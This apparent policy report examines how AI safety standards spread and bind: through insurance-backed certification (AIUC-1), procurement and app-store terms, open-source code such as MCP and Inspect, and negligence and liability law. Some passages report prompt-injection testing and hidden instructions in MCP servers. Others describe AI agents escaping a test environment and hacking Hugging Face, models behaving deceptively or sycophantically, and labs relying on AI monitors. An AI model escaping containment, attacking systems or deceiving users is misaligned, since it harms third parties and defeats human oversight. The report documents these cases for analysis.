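Those limits restrict what insurers can be expected to enforce. Suppose a safeguard reduces the yearly chance of a $1 billion AI accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It cuts society's expected losses by $5 million a year, but cuts an insurer's expected payouts by only $250,000 if the policy is capped at $50 million. The insurer would sensibly ask for cheap measures against chatbot errors and leave out expensive ones against a catastrophe.

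So far insurers ask for little that would count as a standard. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* reports early signs that they consider a company's AI practices when deciding whether to offer cover. According to Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026), the Geneva Association, an insurers' research group, thinks insurability may come to depend on how mature a company's governance is.

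### AIUC-1, a standard with insurance attached

The closest imitation of UL is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in funding. It planned to write a standard, audit agents against it and sell insurance whose price and availability depend on the audit, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025).

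The law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE helped AIUC develop the standard. A consortium of more than 250 security executives from large American companies also contributes, according to KPMG (2026). Most of these companies buy AI agents and want protection from faulty products. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* lists the vendors UiPath and ElevenLabs among the companies that gave technical advice, and both later adopted the standard.

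AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, and outside testers attack each certified agent every quarter, according to Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*. For example, they try to make the agent invent facts or obey malicious instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection). One of KPMG's agents went through more than 900 tests. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate requires no such tests. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, one of its auditors.

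Adoption is still small. Announcements up to November 2026 name at least nine companies with certified agents or platforms, including KPMG, ElevenLabs, the coding companies Cursor and Lovable, and the legal AI company Harvey. One of the latest is BlackLine, which makes software for finance departments (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, makes the main independent criticism in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. The vendor picks its auditor and decides which agent to certify, and AIUC-1 doesn't define "agent". The vendor can meet some of the requirements on safety and harm to society with documents alone. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies, which took fees from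 the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on a badly tested agent because they insure it. That would be a good reason to test carefully, but its strength depends on how much of the loss AIUC carries. Stan reports that certification comes with cover through Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, whereas Mindgard describes the insurance as a separate product that certified companies may buy. If a vendor doesn't buy it, AIUC collects the certification fee and has no claims to pay. Even if the vendor does, underwriters at Lloyd's may bear much of the loss.

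AIUC also lacks two advantages that UL had. Fire insurers had years of claims to learn from, and building owners could hardly do without fire insurance. Few companies have to buy AI insurance, so a vendor that dislikes the standard can usually go without the insurance. An agreement with the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, could help with the first of Zeltser's worries. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported in October that the two organizations would offer a joint certification. The AICPA oversees SOC 2, the security report that many corporate buyers demand from software suppliers, and it doesn't depend on selling AI insurance.

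### What buyers and platforms require

For now, customer demand may be a stronger reason than insurance to get certified. Stan says Lovable's announcement was aimed at procurement teams, and Zeltser thinks the clearest reason to seek AIUC-1 would be that buyers ask for it. Some large companies set conditions for suppliers. Microsoft, for instance, requires ISO/IEC 42001 certificates from some suppliers of AI systems. Governments, cloud providers and app stores also set their own terms.

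| Who drafted the terms | What they require | Who checks | Whom they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House budget office (OMB), April 2025 | Testing before use, an impact assessment and human oversight for AI that affects people's rights or safety | The agency using the system | Federal agencies, except for national security systems; agencies can grant waivers |
| OMB, December 2025 | Language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, with documents about how they work | The agency buying the model | Federal contracts for language models |
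| A network of public buyers backed by the European Commission | Model contract clauses based on the AI Act | The buyer | Public bodies that choose to use them |
| Microsoft, for OpenAI models on its cloud | Filters against hateful, sexual and violent content, among others | Automatic software | All customers, unless Microsoft lets them loosen the filters |
| Apple | The user's permission before an app sends personal data to another company's AI | Apple's app reviewers | Every app in its store |
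| Google | A way to report offensive AI output from inside the app | Google's reviewers, helped by users | Apps in its store that generate content with AI |

The platforms' rules apply to far more companies than AIUC-1 does, because a developer who wants to sell to iPhone users must accept Apple's terms. Browser makers have similar power over websites. But the rules are narrow. They deal with privacy and offensive content, and none requires a developer to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

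The federal terms come closer to a safety standard. An agency has reason to test whether software will disrupt its own work. It has less reason to look for errors that wrongly deny people a benefit, since those errors mostly harm the applicants. OMB's testing rules are meant to make up for this, but the agency checks itself and can waive them.

A buyer can also use its purchasing power to press a developer to loosen its own safety rules. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow its models to be used for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors, and Anthropic sued. The harms in dispute would fall mostly on people outside the contract.

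App stores have weak incentives for much the same reason. They earn commission on many of the apps they carry and rarely pay for the harm those apps cause. In January 2026 three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and its chatbot Grok, which had been producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. Both companies had rules against such content, but neither removed the apps at the time.

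## Open-source adoption: standards that spread as working code

Insurers, card networks and app stores enforce their standards by threatening to withhold their services. A software specification can spread without such a threat if somebody writes a program that implements it and gives it away. Other programmers build on the free code to save themselves work, and as more products use it, developers have more reason to make their own products compatible. In the formula for obedience, free code lowers the cost of complying, *c*, and a growing number of users raises the firm's own gain, *b*.

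### Rough consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the protocols that computers use to exchange data over the internet. It has no members, and anyone can join a working group's mailing list, propose changes and read the finished specifications for free. ISO, by contrast, admits one body per country and sells its documents. The IETF cannot make anyone use what it publishes.

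The motto of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) comes from a 1992 talk by the engineer Dave Clark, who rejected "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code". Running code means that a design programmers have built and tested counts for more than one that looks better on paper. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282; Resnick, 2014) explains rough consensus.

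The chair of a working group should ask whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why. The group then examines each objection and changes the draft if the objection is sound. Sometimes everyone agrees that a flaw is real, but most think it isn't worth fixing and the objector still disagrees. Provided the group has truly considered the objection and can give a reason for overruling it, the chair may then declare rough consensus, which the objector can appeal.

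A hundred people in favour and five against may therefore fall short of rough consensus. If the five warn that a protocol will congest the network and nobody answers the objection, the group cannot go ahead. Resnick also imagines an engineer who loses an argument and gets a hundred people, mostly colleagues, to write in support. The chair asks them for technical reasons, gets no reply, and can proceed with the design that a handful of experts prefer. The 230 voters whom the steel-conduit makers recruited would have made little difference under this rule.

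In meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against an idea, to gauge opinion without counting votes. Resnick complained that some chairs had begun to treat the louder hum as the winner. The method also gives chairs a lot of power, because they judge whether the group has answered an objection well enough.

TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, shows both parts of the motto. Netscape, an early browser company, built the forerunner of TLS in the mid-1990s, and the IETF published the first version of TLS in 1999. Version 1.3 took about four years and 28 drafts. Browser makers tried the drafts on live connections and found that some older network equipment blocked them, so the working group made the new version look more like the old one. Banks asked the group to keep a feature that let them decrypt traffic inside their own networks to look for fraud and faults. The group discussed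 the request at length and turned it down because the feature would also have made it easier for others to decrypt recorded traffic later. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, then published a variant for companies that still wanted the feature.

### Free certificates

Free TLS software existed for many years while most web traffic stayed unencrypted. One obstacle was that a website also needs a certificate, a digital document from an approved issuer confirming that an encryption key belongs to that site. Without one, a browser cannot tell the real site from an impostor. In 2015 the five largest issuers charged an average of $178 a year for a single site, according to FOSSlife's *Open Source Success*. Site owners also had to install certificates and remember to renew them.

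Let's Encrypt, a project of the non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), issued its first certificate in September 2015. It issues certificates automatically and for free. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge that only someone who controls the site can complete, such as putting a particular file at a particular address on the site. Let's Encrypt checks for the file and issues the certificate, and the program repeats the process before the certificate expires. The IETF has published the protocol for this exchange, ACME, so other issuers can use it too.

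By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued more of the valid certificates in use than all other browser-trusted issuers combined, according to the founders' own paper, *Let’s Encrypt* (2019). Hosting companies such as Squarespace and Shopify built the service into their products, so many of their customers got encryption without thinking about it.

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, grew from 30–45 per cent of page loads in Chrome in 2015 to 95–99 per cent around 2020 and has hardly changed since. ISRG (2025) cites Firefox's figures, which are lower and rose from below 30 per cent to about 80 per cent worldwide in roughly five years, and to nearly 95 per cent in the United States. In *A Note from our Executive Director*, ISRG's Aas (2025) gives the starting point as 39 per cent, perhaps because he counts from the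 project's launch rather than its announcement a year earlier.

Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic comes from private sites, such as office intranets and the settings pages of home routers, which cannot easily get certificates. Excluding these sites raises the encrypted share in Chrome on Linux computers from 84 to nearly 97 per cent.

### Browser makers as enforcers

A certificate is useful only if browsers accept it. The major browser makers decide which issuers to trust, and visitors to a site with a certificate from any other issuer see a full-page warning, which few businesses can accept. Even Let's Encrypt could launch only because IdenTrust, an established issuer, vouched for its certificates.

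Certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules in the CA/Browser Forum. The Forum cannot punish an issuer that breaks them, but a browser maker can stop trusting that issuer.

| Issuer | When browsers acted | What went wrong | What became of the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | 2011 | Attackers obtained more than 200 false certificates, and the company didn't warn Mozilla | Bankruptcy |
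| Symantec | 2017–2018 | It let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight | Sold to DigiCert |
| Entrust | 2024 | Repeated rule-breaking and unmet promises to improve | Sold to Sectigo |
| eMudhra | 2026 | Outsiders could easily work out eight of its secret keys | Company announced its withdrawal |

Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) announced the company's removal from Firefox six weeks after DigiNotar had found some of the false certificates it had issued. Attackers had already used them, mainly to spy on people in Iran. Mozilla had kept Comodo, which had also issued false certificates that year, because Comodo reported the problem immediately. The Dutch government obtained an exemption for its own websites, which relied on DigiNotar, but changed its mind after auditing the company.

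In the comments, a reader named Ken Dawber objected that Mozilla was acting as "judge, jury and executioner", and that DigiNotar's innocent customers would suffer. Daniel Veditz replied for Mozilla that DigiNotar had no right to Mozilla's trust and that anyone who disagreed could use another browser. That answer is weaker now than it was in 2011, because Chrome has since grown to about two-thirds of the market, and an issuer that Chrome rejects has little left to sell to public websites.

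Symantec was so large that removing it at once would have broken many sites. After a public debate, Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) gave site owners until October 2018 to finish replacing their certificates. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the decision as a consensus among browser makers. Google later punished Entrust for unreliability rather than a known attack, accusing it in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) of six years of compliance failures. Entrust replied in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) that it had misread the Forum's rules, and that the further errors it made while correcting this were unrelated to security.

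Browser makers can also act fast. Mozilla received a report about eMudhra's keys on a Saturday evening in October and blocked the affected certificates in Firefox within three hours (Jackson, *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*). eMudhra soon said it would leave the business. Google still decided that Chrome would trust no new eMudhra certificates after 16 November, because eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the problem was limited to those eight keys (Chrome Root Program, *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, 2026).

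Browser makers can overrule the Forum too. In 2019 issuers voted down a proposal to limit new certificates to about 13 months, which would have reduced how long a stolen key is useful. Apple then announced that Safari would reject longer-lived certificates issued from September 2020, and other browser makers followed. In December 2026 Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gave issuers a little over three months to stop using one common type of key, as part of a move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

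### What the code did and what the browsers did

Browser makers also put pressure on website owners. From January 2017 Chrome labelled unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and from July 2018 it labelled all unencrypted pages. The main browsers also supported HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's basic protocol published in 2015, only on encrypted sites. The IETF had not made encryption compulsory in HTTP/2, but owners who wanted the extra speed had to encrypt their sites anyway.

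The free certificates made this pressure much more effective. Suppose the "Not secure" label would cost a small shop $60 a year in lost sales. The owner would do better to accept that penalty than to pay $178 for a certificate, but would do better still to install a free one that takes $20 worth of time. The chance of being caught, *p*, is close to 1 because the browser checks every page it loads.

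Free certificates and browser warnings were never tested separately, but the timing gives some clues about their effects. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and Moura, 2016) found that Let's Encrypt was already succeeding at the cheaper end of the hosting market in its first year. Chrome had not yet begun to use the "Not secure" label, so price and convenience probably explain much of that early growth. Google had also encouraged encryption since 2014 by slightly favouring encrypted sites in its search results, and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance had prompted many technology companies to encrypt more.

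The plateau after 2020 is better evidence for the browsers' influence. Certificates were free by then, yet some large companies still sent visitors through unencrypted addresses. Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies with the most such traffic and found that many had not given the change attention, though it was not especially hard for them.

In October 2026 Chrome began to ask users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that people often overlooked the old label, which appeared only after the browser had made the risky connection. The stricter warning was practical because few sites would trigger it. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. If Chrome had done the same in 2015, the warnings would have appeared constantly, and people would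 probably have learned to ignore them or switched browsers.

### The Model Context Protocol

Each connection between an AI assistant and a tool, such as a calendar or a company's file search, used to need its own code, so linking 10 assistants to 50 tools could take 500 connectors. With a shared protocol, each assistant and each tool needs only one connector, for a total of 60. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this purpose in November 2024, along with free code libraries and some ready-made connectors. The owner of a tool runs a program called an MCP server, which lists what the tool can do and carries out the assistant's requests.

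OpenAI adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP), developed by a competitor, in March 2025, and Google announced support soon afterwards. In its first-year review, the Model Context Protocol (2025) team reported more than 97 million library downloads a month and 10,000 active servers. Downloads exaggerate the number of users because automated systems repeatedly fetch the same library. Support from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot is a better sign of MCP's position. The protocol has become a de facto standard, and *MCP Foundation 2026*, from mcp.directory, a website about MCP, describes its win as no longer an open question.

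On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a new body within the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. OpenAI and the payments company Block also contributed projects. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes the aim as a neutral home for open-source agent technology. The Agentic AI Foundation has since announced 97 new members. NIST has included support for community-led agent protocols in its own initiative.

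The transfer made it harder for Anthropic to take the protocol back, but changed little about how MCP develops. The foundation's board handles money and membership, while the project's maintainers decide technical questions. Anyone can propose a change, but a maintainer has to sponsor it, and a small group of core maintainers decides whether to accept it. The change also needs a working implementation before it becomes final. Lead maintainers, originally the two people who created MCP at Anthropic, can veto the core maintainers' decision. The IETF also insists on running code, but it rejects giving individuals this kind of authority.

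Much of MCP's security was added after developers had begun adopting it. The first version mainly suited tools on the user's own computer and had no standard way for a remote server to check who was connecting. The March 2025 revision added one, based on the existing OAuth standard. In June the maintainers tightened the rules so that a dishonest server could not easily reuse a user's credentials elsewhere, but the specification still left authorisation optional. By then developers had put many servers online, and security researchers found some that let anyone in.

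A server that has proved its identity can still pass on text with hidden instructions, so better login checks do not solve prompt injection. The specification's maintainers recommend that a person be able to refuse an agent's actions, but they acknowledge that the protocol cannot enforce such safeguards. The companies that make the assistants can do more, and OpenAI and Anthropic review the connectors they list in their own directories, much as browser makers vet certificate issuers. But they also let users connect to servers outside those directories, so a developer whose server fails the review can still find users.

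### Safetensors and Inspect

Two tools more closely connected to safety have also spread as free code. The first, safetensors, is a format for storing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers used to share weights in a format that could also contain program code, which might run as soon as someone opened the file. In 2022 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, released safetensors, which holds a short index followed by the numbers and has no place for executable code. Hugging Face and two AI research groups paid an outside security firm to examine the software, and after a favourable review in 2023 Hugging Face began making the format its default.

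Safetensors also loads faster. Hugging Face reported that it cut the time to load one very large model onto eight processors from ten minutes to 45 seconds. This gave developers who never worried about malicious files a reason to switch, and switching protected anyone who downloaded their models.

The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free software tool for testing AI models, in May 2024. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks, a method for the model to attempt them and a way to score the results. Inspect runs the test on models from different developers and records what happened. This saves evaluators from building their own testing software, and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, switched to Inspect from the software it had built. Evaluators also share their tests so that others can rerun them.

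Safetensors removes one danger from every file saved in that format, whatever the user intends, but it doesn't change the model's behaviour, so a model that gives dangerous advice will still give it. Inspect makes it easier to look for dangers, but leaves the choice of test and the pass mark to the evaluator. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 20 per cent of attempts. The score is 20 per cent if an evaluator allows one attempt, but 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67 per cent, if another allows five independent attempts and counts any success. Both can use Inspect correctly, and a developer that wants to appear safe will prefer the first method.

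### Where free code falls short

Safetensors and MCP spread because they helped the people who adopted them. Compatibility standards have long had this advantage over costly safety measures. Giving away the code for a safeguard saves developers the expense of writing it, but some safeguards remain expensive to use. A filter that slows a model and turns away paying customers costs the developer money every day. Open-source licences also let a developer copy a program without its filter.

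Defaults help because most people never change them, but anyone can. Chrome's users can switch off the new warning, and a company can make its own computers trust an issuer that Google has removed. Hugging Face's software can still run code supplied with a model if the user allows it. Letting users change a default is usually reasonable when they bear the risk. It is less reassuring for an AI safeguard that protects other people, because the person with the most reason to switch it off may be the one it is meant to stop.

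Free code also needs maintainers. In 2014 researchers found a serious flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that a large share of websites used for TLS. The project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Large technology companies that had relied on the code for years quickly put up money after the flaw became public. ISRG worries that a service people never have to think about may similarly struggle to raise money.

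Paying members solve that problem and gain influence in return. The Agentic AI Foundation's top tier of members includes Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies have good reasons to pay for reliable connections between their products, and their customers will press them to keep those connections secure. Someone who is not a customer of any of them, but whose medical records leak through another company's agent, lacks that leverage. That person can propose a change to MCP, like anyone else, but has to find a maintainer willing to sponsor it.

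## Courts and liability: when a standard decides who pays

A patient whose medical records leak through a company's AI agent can sue the company even if the patient has no contract with it and had no influence over the protocol it used. A judge or jury then has to decide whether the company was careful enough, and lawyers on both sides will look for a published standard to support their case. A voluntary standard can therefore cost a company money even if the company never agreed to follow it.

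### How courts judge care

In English-speaking countries, an injured person who sues usually claims negligence. They must show that the defendant had a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and caused the injury as a result. Reasonable care is the care a sensible person would have taken in the defendant's position.

Judge Learned Hand turned this into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Let *B* be the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of the accident it would prevent, and *L* the loss. Leaving the precaution out is negligent when

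*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose an AI developer could isolate its test network for $3 million a year. This would cut the yearly chance that an agent escapes and damages another company from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. If the average damage would be $50 million, the precaution prevents 0.08 × $50 million = $4 million of expected harm a year, which is more than it costs, so omitting it is negligent. If the average damage were $20 million, the precaution would prevent only $1.6 million, and the developer could reasonably omit it.

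Courts rarely have such numbers, especially for a new technology, so a standard often takes the place of the calculation. In most American states, an injured person can show the jury that the defendant ignored a voluntary standard, and a defendant can show that it followed one. The standard is only evidence, and the jury may disagree with the committee that wrote it. But a company that departs from a well-known standard may have to explain why in court, which gives it a reason to comply.

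### The T.J. Hooper

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. A radio station had broadcast storm warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver. Other tugs heard the forecast and took shelter. The tugs' owner could point out that only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, while the rest left crews to bring their own.

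Hand's court held the owner liable anyway in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). A radio receiver was cheap, and a warning would have kept the tugs in port. Hand wrote that common practice is usually a fair measure of prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts ultimately decide what prudence requires.

The trial judge had found that radios were almost universal on coastal tugs, because so many captains brought their own. The law professor Richard Epstein has since argued that the owner had fallen below the custom of the trade. On that view, Hand didn't need the rule to decide the case. American courts have applied the rule ever since, although they still mostly judge doctors by the customs of their profession.

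The rule partly fills the gap that antitrust law leaves when every manufacturer on a committee agrees to a limit that is too loose. An injured customer can sue, and the manufacturers cannot win simply by showing that they all followed the same limit. But the manufacturers learn what the law required only after the accident, from jurors who know what happened.

### Breaking a standard that is law

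A standard has more force in court once a legislature or agency has made it compulsory. In many American states, breaking a safety law without an excuse is negligence in itself (negligence *per se*), so the jury does not have to decide what a reasonable person would have done. In California, a violation creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut, and some states treat a violation only as evidence of negligence.

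The law that was broken must have been meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened and to protect the kind of person who was harmed. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner broke an order to keep animals in pens, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. The plaintiff lost because the order was meant to stop the spread of disease. By contrast, a child trapped by the drop side of a crib sold in 2012 suffers the kind of injury that the federal crib rule was meant to prevent.

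Violating a safety law hurts a company's case more than complying helps it. Compliance with rules under the Consumer Product Safety Act does not relieve a company of liability under state law. A crib maker whose product passes every required test can still lose a lawsuit if a jury finds that a reasonable manufacturer would have noticed another danger and fixed it.

### When a federal standard blocks the claim

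Federal law overrides conflicting state law, including negligence law, so a federal standard can end a case. Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda Accord that had seat belts but no airbag, and sued, arguing that the car should have had one. The federal standard for that year required only some of a manufacturer's cars to have airbags or other automatic restraints. The Department of Transportation wanted companies to introduce a mix of devices gradually, partly because it feared that the public would turn against airbags.

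In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for Honda. The majority reasoned that a state duty to install airbags in every car like the one at issue would have defeated the federal plan. It reached this result even though the federal statute, much like the one on consumer products, preserved common-law liability.

*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) shows that whether a federal standard blocks a lawsuit can depend on the regulator's reasons for it. Thanh Williamson died in a minivan crash while wearing a lap belt without a shoulder strap. The federal standard let manufacturers choose either type for that seat, and Mazda argued that a lawsuit would take the choice away. The Supreme Court unanimously let the family sue because preserving that choice was not an important aim of the standard. The Department of Transportation had allowed lap belts mainly because it doubted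 that shoulder belts there were worth the cost.

An AI developer cannot use the NIST framework to block state claims the way Honda used the airbag standard, because the framework is voluntary and a state court can demand more without contradicting any federal rule. A future federal AI regulation could block such claims if the agency deliberately left developers a choice of safeguards. Congress could also expressly block them by statute.

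### Safe harbours for following NIST

A safe harbour protects a firm that followed a named standard from some liability. Texas has one in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. The Act bans developing or using AI systems with certain intentions, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the firm can't fix.

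A defendant escapes liability under the Act if it discovers the violation through an internal review while substantially complying with a recognised framework, such as the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to NIST's main framework. A defendant that discovers the violation through testing is also protected, even if it follows no framework. The protection is therefore narrower than the term "NIST safe harbour" suggests. It does not cover a negligence suit by an injured person. Because the Act refers to the latest version of the profile, NIST can change the terms of the protection without a vote in Texas.

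Colorado's AI Act of 2024 offered a similar defence to companies whose high-risk systems discriminated, if they found and cured the violation and otherwise followed the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Legislators postponed the Act until June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189. The new law takes effect in January 2027 and drops both the risk-management duties and the defence for following a framework.

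Ohio's 2018 data breach law goes further than either, because it applies to lawsuits by victims. It gives a business that reasonably conforms to a recognised cybersecurity framework a defence against claims that poor security caused the breach.

The argument for safe harbours is that they get firms to adopt standards. Suppose a company expects to face a $5 million lawsuit that it has a 50 per cent chance of losing, and following a standard would cost $1 million. If compliance is only evidence of care and lowers the chance of losing to 40 per cent, it saves the company $500,000 on average, so the company will not adopt the standard. If a safe harbour makes compliance a complete defence, it saves $2.5 million on average, and the company will adopt it.

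But this lawsuit then gives the company no reason to do anything more. An extra $100,000 safeguard that would prevent the accident saves the company nothing, because it would have won the case anyway. If a statute in 1928 had protected every tug that carried the customary equipment, Hand could not have considered the lack of a radio. This protection gives companies on the committee a further motive to keep the standard low.

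How serious this is depends on the standard. The crib standard has tests that a product can fail, so a defence based on it would at least reward a measurable improvement. The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 let a company decide how much risk to accept, so a complete defence for following them would reward good record-keeping. A presumption of care that an injured person could rebut seems safer, since it would still encourage adoption but let a court hold a company liable for an obvious omission.

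### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Under European product liability law, a person injured by a defective product can recover compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. They must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Directive 2024/2853 extends this regime, which dates from 1985, to software, including AI systems. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

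Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. If hiring software rejects an applicant because she is a woman, she would need to rely on discrimination law instead. The Commission abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, so national law still governs claims based on fault.

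Under Article 10, a court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that the product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk that caused the damage. This is close to the American test under which the owner of the sheep lost. The court must also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence the court has ordered it to disclose, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. In very complex cases, the court can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

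Departing from a harmonised standard does not trigger the presumption of defect, because the standard is optional. Breaching most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems is also unlikely to trigger it until those requirements start to apply in December 2027. Until then, a claimant has to rely on other safety laws or prove the defect directly.

Following a harmonised standard is not in itself a defence. If a robot mower passes the standard's test with an upright dummy and then injures a toddler lying on the grass, the maker can use the test to argue that it broke no safety requirement. The court will still ask whether the mower was as safe as people are entitled to expect. The Directive excuses a manufacturer if complying with legal requirements caused the defect. A voluntary standard does not seem to count as a legal requirement, even though the Court of Justice regards harmonised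 standards as part of EU law.

Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the Court of Justice held that the test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not the safety standards in use in the industry. Much as in *The T.J. Hooper*, following industry practice does not by itself protect a defendant from liability.

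### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing. The suit does not include a negligence claim.

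In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta describes a standard of care. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without "the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". The opening pages name no technical standard that defines "necessary" and rely instead on what OpenAI knew and had promised.

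According to Bonta, OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models could behave deceptively. He says it removed protections from experimental models, ran them in a test environment they could escape, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that they had done so. He also says it had assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. Bonta adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

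The emphasis on knowledge probably reflects California's law of public nuisance. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court held paint companies responsible for lead paint in houses because they had promoted it while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI's assurances also matter to the unfair competition claim, which the state can win by showing that the assurances were likely to mislead people.

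California wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender profits. Stanciuc reports that the state also seeks $2,500 per violation. Counting each of 80 incidents once would bring the penalties to $200,000, but courts can count misleading statements instead. In an earlier case, they found roughly 240,000 in Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh and imposed $302 million in penalties.

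OpenAI has so far answered in the press. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports the company has published. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court.

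The remark about other laboratories may be true and still not help OpenAI much, because it resembles the tug owner's argument that few other owners supplied radios. Evidence that no laboratory knew how to contain such agents at a reasonable cost would help OpenAI more.

### What a court can use instead of an AI standard

A developer's own promises are the easiest benchmark to find, and OpenAI's include a legal commitment. California attorney general Rob Bonta's office approved the company's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that required security measures, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Florida's complaint against OpenAI also uses the company's own words, quoting its admission that the model GPT-4o had become "overly supportive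 but disingenuous", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

Under this benchmark, a company that publishes a strict policy and falls short of it is easier to sue than one that promised nothing, so lawyers will advise developers to keep their policies vague. Hand's test avoids this problem because it weighs a precaution's cost against the harm it would prevent, whether or not the company promised to take the precaution.

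A court could also borrow from older fields. Isolating a dangerous program from the internet is ordinary computer security, and an expert witness could explain how well OpenAI did it without waiting for ISO to finish a standard on agents. Lecher (2026) reports in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that OpenAI said in August it was building more isolated test environments and restricting internet access. California's rules of evidence generally forbid using such later improvements to prove that a company was at fault earlier, because companies would otherwise hesitate to make them. The improvements could still help show that another developer had a practical precaution available.

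Industry practice offers a lower benchmark. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports METR's testimony to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain those models. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a jury could find this practice careless even if it accepts that the practice is normal.

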